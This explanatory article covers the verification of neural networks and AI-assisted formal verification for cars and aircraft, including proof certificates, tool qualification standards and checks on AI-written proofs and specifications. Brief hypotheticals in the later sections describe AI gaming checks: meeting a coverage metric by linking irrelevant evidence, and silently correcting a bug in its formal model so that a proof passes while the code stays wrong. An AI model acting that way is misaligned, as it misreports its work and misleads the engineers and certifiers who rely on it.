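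No tool got credit for more than 14 proofs, so the other 46 properties are probably all false. If so, α,β-CROWN's one penalty and NeuralSAT's eight must concern false properties, but the published results don't show whether the tools reported false proofs or supplied invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's penalty is more surprising because its developers proposed this benchmark. Six of the 13 tools have no result on this benchmark, including ACT, for which the test would have been most useful.

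A benchmark like this can reveal a bug but can't show that none are left. The 2024 version caught the pooling error only because Zhou and colleagues happened to include a network whose windows moved by an unusual distance.

### Proofs that another program can check

A better remedy is for the verifier to output its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. The engineer then has to trust the checker instead of the verifier.

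The small network shows what such a certificate contains. To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, the solver shows that y > 2.5 leads to a contradiction in each of three cases. In the case where both ReLUs pass their inputs through,

y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁.

In this case, the certificate assigns a multiplier of 1 to each equation and 2 to x₁ ≤ 1. Adding the multiplied constraints gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

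The certificate is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers for each final case. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, does the additions and looks for the contradiction. The solver may have taken hours to find the right cases, but the checker doesn't have to search. Real certificates also record intermediate facts, with multipliers to prove each one. For example, a certificate might record that a certain ReLU never receives a negative input.

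*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates of this kind for Marabou. At first, Marabou's own checker verified them, and according to Cordeiro and colleagues, it also uses floating-point arithmetic. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) improved on this with PICID, a tool that combines Marabou with a solver for logic problems. PICID writes its certificates in a standard format, Alethe, and an independent program, Carcara, checks them with exact arithmetic. Carcara is much smaller than PICID, though nobody has formally verified it. One formally verified checker for neural network proofs exists, but it only works on small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use.

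Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks from the competition. These are the results when it used 16 processor cores:

| Benchmark | Properties proved | Valid certificates | Average time to prove | Average time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 618 s | 1,014 s |
| Safety of controllers | 10 | 6 | 158 s | 71 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 263 | 216 | 124 s | 244 s |
| Handwritten digits | 215 | 207 | 520 s | 263 s |

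They report that over 99% of the certificates were valid, counting only the 532 that the checker finished. PICID reported 598 proofs in total, and 527 of them (88%) ended with a valid certificate. Of the other 71, 54 had no certificate because PICID settled the property during preparation, before it started to record a proof. Another 12 checks ran out of time or memory, three certificates had gaps, and two were invalid.

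PICID tests each list of multipliers before recording it and marks the step as unproved if rounding errors have spoiled the list. The resulting gaps in the certificate can help engineers spot an unreliable verdict. In one query about a controller, PICID reported a proof although Marabou had found a violation. The certificate had gaps in the parts of the search where the error could have occurred, so an engineer who looked at it would have known not to trust the verdict.

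### What certificates cost

PICID is much slower than the best verifiers. With up to 90 minutes per query, it proved 110 of the ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139 in the competition with a limit of 116 seconds. On the sentence classifiers, PICID proved 263 properties with up to 30 minutes each, and α,β-CROWN proved 418 with up to 20 seconds. The hardware differed, but α,β-CROWN also uses fast approximate methods that PICID does not use because they are hard to turn into detailed proofs. Writing the certificate takes a smaller share of the time. For Marabou, producing the standard format instead of its own increased the time per proof by 18% to 60%.

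NeuralSAT can also produce certificates, but they leave out more of the reasoning, so the checker has to call an optimisation program repeatedly. That program uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could share NeuralSAT's rounding problems. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 135 properties in 76 seconds on average, but only 58 of them ended with a valid certificate, and the checker took 47 minutes on average.

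Certificate size is another obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a certificate grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. A counterexample is never longer than one input. The difference is probably unavoidable, since short certificates for every true property would imply that NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

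Certificates can still be made smaller in practice. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that deletes recorded facts the proof never uses. The best version reduced certificate size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

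Errors can remain even when a certificate is valid. PICID translates the network file into constraints before it starts its proof, and the certificate doesn't cover this translation. If PICID translated a pooling layer incorrectly, the checker would accept a correct proof about the wrong network. The exact arithmetic applies to the ideal network, so the certificate also doesn't cover rounding on the car's computer. However, engineers can test the translation more easily than a whole verifier, by running the original network on many inputs and checking that the outputs satisfy the constraints.

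### Rules for tools in aircraft and cars

Certifiers already have rules for tools that replace human review of ordinary software. In aviation, the main document is DO-330, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers must qualify a tool if nobody checks its output and it replaces or reduces a step that the aviation software standard requires.

The required level depends on the harm an error in the tool could do. A program that generates code can put a fault into the aircraft, so for the most critical software it needs the strictest level, TQL-1. A verifier can only miss a fault that is already there, so it usually needs the lowest level, TQL-5, or TQL-4 if developers of critical software also use its results to skip other checks.

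At TQL-5, developers mainly have to describe what the tool does and under what conditions, then show by testing that it matches the description where they will use it. For a neural network verifier, the description should list the supported layers and their settings. If auto_LiRPA's description had listed pooling layers with any stride as supported, a test of that claim could have exposed the bug.

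Certificates could make qualification much easier. If a qualified checker examines every proof the solver produces, there is a good argument that only the checker needs qualification. The maker could then update the solver without qualifying each new version. But the translation from network to constraints would still need separate evidence that it is correct.

DO-330 covers tools but not which checks a neural network needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed that question in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The paper treats the trained model and the version converted for the aircraft's computer as separate things to verify. EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, set up a joint group in 2019 to write ARP6983, also called ED-324, a standard for developing and certifying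 machine learning in aviation.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in cars, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and includes guidance on how much confidence to place in AI software tools. Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate a tool by whether its failure could introduce or miss a safety fault, and by how likely they are to notice the failure. They need more evidence about the tool if they are less likely to notice. An independent proof checker would also help here, because it would make a false proof from the solver much harder to overlook.

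## Can AI do the work that still falls to people?

An AI-written program, vibecheck, came second of 13 in the 2026 verification competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which university teams have developed for years. Wehbe and Bak also worked on an updated version of nnenum, Bak's older verifier, which came 11th.

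V&V tools still leave work to engineers, such as writing requirements, proofs, test scenarios and safety arguments. Some people expect AI to take over most of this work. Others object that this only replaces one problem with another, because engineers then have to trust the AI. Which side is right depends largely on whether a program can check the AI's output. If a reliable checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it, but no program can confirm that a list of hazards is complete.

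### Checking a verifier that AI wrote

vibecheck had no penalties in the competition, which is encouraging but says little about its proofs, because vibecheck itself found most of the counterexamples that could have exposed a false one. α,β-CROWN found 21 more. There were therefore probably at least 21 false properties that vibecheck failed to refute, and it didn't report a proof of any that another tool refuted. No errors in 21 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 13% on such properties. This limit applies just as much to verifiers that people wrote by hand, several of which did have penalties.

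Wehbe and Bak's competition entry lists the methods that vibecheck combines but doesn't describe how they tested the code. ACT, another entrant, has a suitable built-in test, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks for values outside the bounds that the verifier calculated. In the small network from the section on solvers, y can reach 2. If a faulty verifier claimed that y never exceeds 1.8, a single sample near x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would expose the error. Sampling can miss a bug, though, so proof certificates would be better evidence.

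### Proofs about ordinary software

In the programming languages Dafny and Verus, programmers write conditions next to the code, such as "the result is never negative", and a solver tries to prove them. In Lean and Rocq, the user writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Proof writing is the easiest of these tasks to hand over to AI, because a language model can try any number of proofs and the tool will reject the ones that don't work.

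Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, which would take a person more than 30 years to read at one line per second. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but someone should read the statements that Claude proved.

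Security properties are probably a favourable case because one rule can apply to many programs. For example, almost no program should write outside the memory reserved for it. Engineers can state that rule once and reuse it, whereas a rule about when a car should brake is specific to the car.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps at the time but still needed an expert as "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in under two weeks in 2026, so writing proofs no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

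AI could write proofs about an emergency brake's controller, run-time monitor and fallback, much as an AI coding tool did for ScenicProver's simulated drone. But the brake's pedestrian detector can run exactly as programmed and still miss a pedestrian.

Asking an AI to look for bugs is less reliable than having it write something that a program can check. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of a blockchain found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. FlowCheck (Wu, 2026) lets users state how information should flow through an application, for instance that an item they add should appear in their basket, and translates this into a fixed analysis of the code. In four web applications written by Claude Code, it flagged all 30 violations that Wu had planted, with no false positives, while none of three language models found them all.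 The test favors FlowCheck because Wu planted violations of the kind of rule it checks. The test also doesn't show how often users would state the right rules.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes that people stop deploying the most powerful neural networks and instead use them to write formally verified software. He conjectures that more capable networks can turn a larger share of what they have learned into code. If this worked for driving, engineers could replace the pedestrian detector with a program they could read. But they would still need a formal requirement to verify the program against, and nobody has one for recognising a pedestrian.

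### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose an engineer wants a controller to brake fully whenever an obstacle is within 22 metres, and asks an AI to write the requirement, the program and the proof. A verifier could accept all of these:

| Formal requirement | A program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The braking force is "acceptable", where the definition of "acceptable" is true of every number | One that never brakes |
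| Brake fully whenever the distance is below 22 and above 30 | One that never brakes |
| Brake fully whenever the distance is below 22, but the sensor reports feet | One that brakes only when the obstacle is 6.7 metres away |

Each proof would be correct and worthless. At 50 km/h, the car in the last row would hit the obstacle.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes auditing AI-written proofs in stages. An auditor checks whether the verifier accepted the proof, then whether the proved condition refers to a definition in a separate specification, and finally whether that definition captures what people wanted. A program can do the first two checks. The requirement in the top row could pass both, because the second check covers only whether the condition refers to a definition, not what that definition means.

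Programs can catch some empty requirements in other ways. A solver can show that no distance is both below 22 and above 30. Engineers can also try each requirement on a program that never brakes, and reject the requirement if the program passes. Neither check would catch the mistake about feet, because the formula is sensible and the error comes from not knowing the sensor's unit. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 1997 argument that meeting a specification satisfies the real requirement only in combination with such knowledge of the domain.

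A requirement can also leave out valid cases. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written code and proofs in Lean, includes a task in which a number k can be as large as the number of different values in a list. A language model wrote a condition requiring k to be smaller. For the list 4, 4, 7, 9, the proof would cover k = 1 and k = 2 but not k = 3, so the program could do anything in that case. One of the benchmark's test cases used the excluded value and exposed the error. An engineer with a new requirement would have to think of that test case.

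### From prose to logic

If AI writes the formal requirement, programs can check much of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking that generated specifications are grammatical, use consistent types, can be satisfied, trace to the system's requirements and agree with the system's observed behaviour. The last check needs care, because a specification that agrees with everything a faulty system does will include the system's faults.

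AI can also help check whether a proved statement matches the original requirement. *New open tool* describes claimcheck, which has a language model translate proved statements back into English without seeing the requirement. It then compares the translation with the requirement and flags differences. This would probably expose the condition that accepts every braking force, since an accurate translation would be "the braking force can be anything".

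Translating the formula back into plain language could miss subtler errors. An example is the requirement "keep the brakes on until the pedestrian has left the lane". In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires that the pedestrian eventually leaves. If someone collapses in the lane and never leaves, a car that correctly keeps its brakes on violates the formula. A language model could still translate the formula back into the original sentence, and the comparison would find no difference. Concrete examples would work better here, because an engineer reading a list of runs that violate the formula could notice that one of them is the right behaviour.

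Using a different language model for the comparison may not help as much as it seems. If two models each misread 10% of requirements, both would misread the same 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if their errors were correlated. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, and highly correlated among larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

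A similar problem arises when AI translates existing code into a formal model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of Anthropic's own software, mostly in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. For example, if the code uses "less than" where it should use "at most", and the AI silently corrects this in its formal model, the proof will succeed but the bug will remain in the code. They conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Their company sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument seems right.

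### Scenarios

Language models can also write test scenarios, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that they use a structured language. A program can check that the scenario runs, that the cars don't start inside one another and that the planned situation occurs. The VIVAS results showed that the last check matters even when AI doesn't write the scenarios.

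No program can tell reliably whether a scenario is realistic. The chatbot that rephrased questions for safeNLP sometimes changed their meaning. A model that writes driving scenarios could make a similar mistake, such as producing a cyclist who swerves across three lanes when asked for "a cautious cyclist."

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. In a search for failures, an unrealistic scenario wastes some computing time and perhaps a few hours of an engineer's time, while a useful one produces a crash that anyone can replay. AI should be well suited to such a search, and it may suggest situations that engineers missed, such as a shadow that looks like an obstacle. An estimate of the failure rate is much more easily distorted, because it also depends on how often each situation occurs, and engineers shouldn't leave those frequencies to a language model.

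### Assurance cases

Assurance cases involve a lot of routine writing, so automation is attractive. For the computer that controls an emergency brake, for example, engineers have to list how each part of the hardware can fail and whether the system would detect the failure. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) estimate that this takes 6 to 12 months of expert work.

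Andreasyan and colleagues propose that language models draft the analysis and the safety argument from existing documents. A database would link each requirement to its implementation, the checks on it, the resulting evidence and the relevant clause of the standard. The model would have to draw on these links, which should make invented facts less likely. The proposal is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they still want experts to review everything the model writes.

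A program can check that every claim has evidence attached, that the cited test report exists and that the report concerns the current version of the software, but not whether the evidence is good enough. Andreasyan and colleagues propose, among other measures, the share of clauses in the standard with automatically generated links to evidence. An AI could score 100% by linking every clause to an irrelevant report. Complete links also wouldn't reveal a hazard that both the engineers and the AI had missed.

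It is also unclear what evidence a certifier would accept. In April 2026, Andreasyan and colleagues wrote that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL had not yet established formal acceptance criteria for evidence generated by machine learning. They made this claim in a paper about processors and did not base it on a survey. The lack of criteria should matter least for proofs, because a carmaker can ask the assessor to trust the proof checker instead of the AI. For a safety argument drafted by AI, the assessor would have to rely on the people who reviewed it.

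### A different check for each piece of work

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, turns these differences into a procedure. Engineers divide a project into units of work and decide for each whether AI should take part, how to accept the result and what to do if the evidence is insufficient. For an emergency brake, Tan's categories might look like this:

| Role of AI | How engineers accept the result | Possible use |
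|---|---|---|
| Produces the work | A program checks it against an approved formal requirement | Proofs about the controller |
| Produces the work | A statistical rule, set using cases with known answers, accepts or rejects it | Labelling recorded images |
| Produces a draft | An authorised person accepts or rejects it | Safety argument |
| Gives advice | An authorised person does the work | Choosing the hazards to cover |
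| None | Engineers keep using an established program | Calculating stopping distances |
| None | Engineers record why AI should not take part | Decision to release the car |

Tan doesn't rank these arrangements, because they give different kinds of assurance. A formal check is only as good as the formal requirement, and Tan stresses that approving a requirement doesn't prove it matches what people need.

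To show that at most 1% of the labels accepted by the statistical rule are wrong, engineers need about 300 accepted labels without a mistake, according to the 3/N rule. They need new evidence when the AI changes, because the guarantee covers only the version they tested. Tan also requires the statistical rule to accept a minimum share of labels, since a rule that rejected every label would never accept a wrong one.

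Human reviewers may trust AI-written drafts too much. Tan cites evidence that both experts and beginners rely too much on automation, and that training alone doesn't prevent this. In another study Tan cites, explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. A fluent 200-page safety argument could have the same effect on a tired reviewer. Carmakers could measure this by planting a few errors in AI-written drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

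Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, which involved 17 units of work. An AI wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses by dividing the part into small cells. Engineers normally repeat this calculation with smaller cells to check whether the results stop changing. The stresses looked favourable, but Tan's preset rules required stronger evidence that they had stopped changing. The procedure therefore sent the stress criteria to an engineer to judge instead of passing them.

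Tan designed and ran this single case and doesn't claim that it shows the wing part is safe or that AI saved time. But the stress result is a good example of what the framework adds, because a program that only compared the calculated stresses with the limits would have passed the part.
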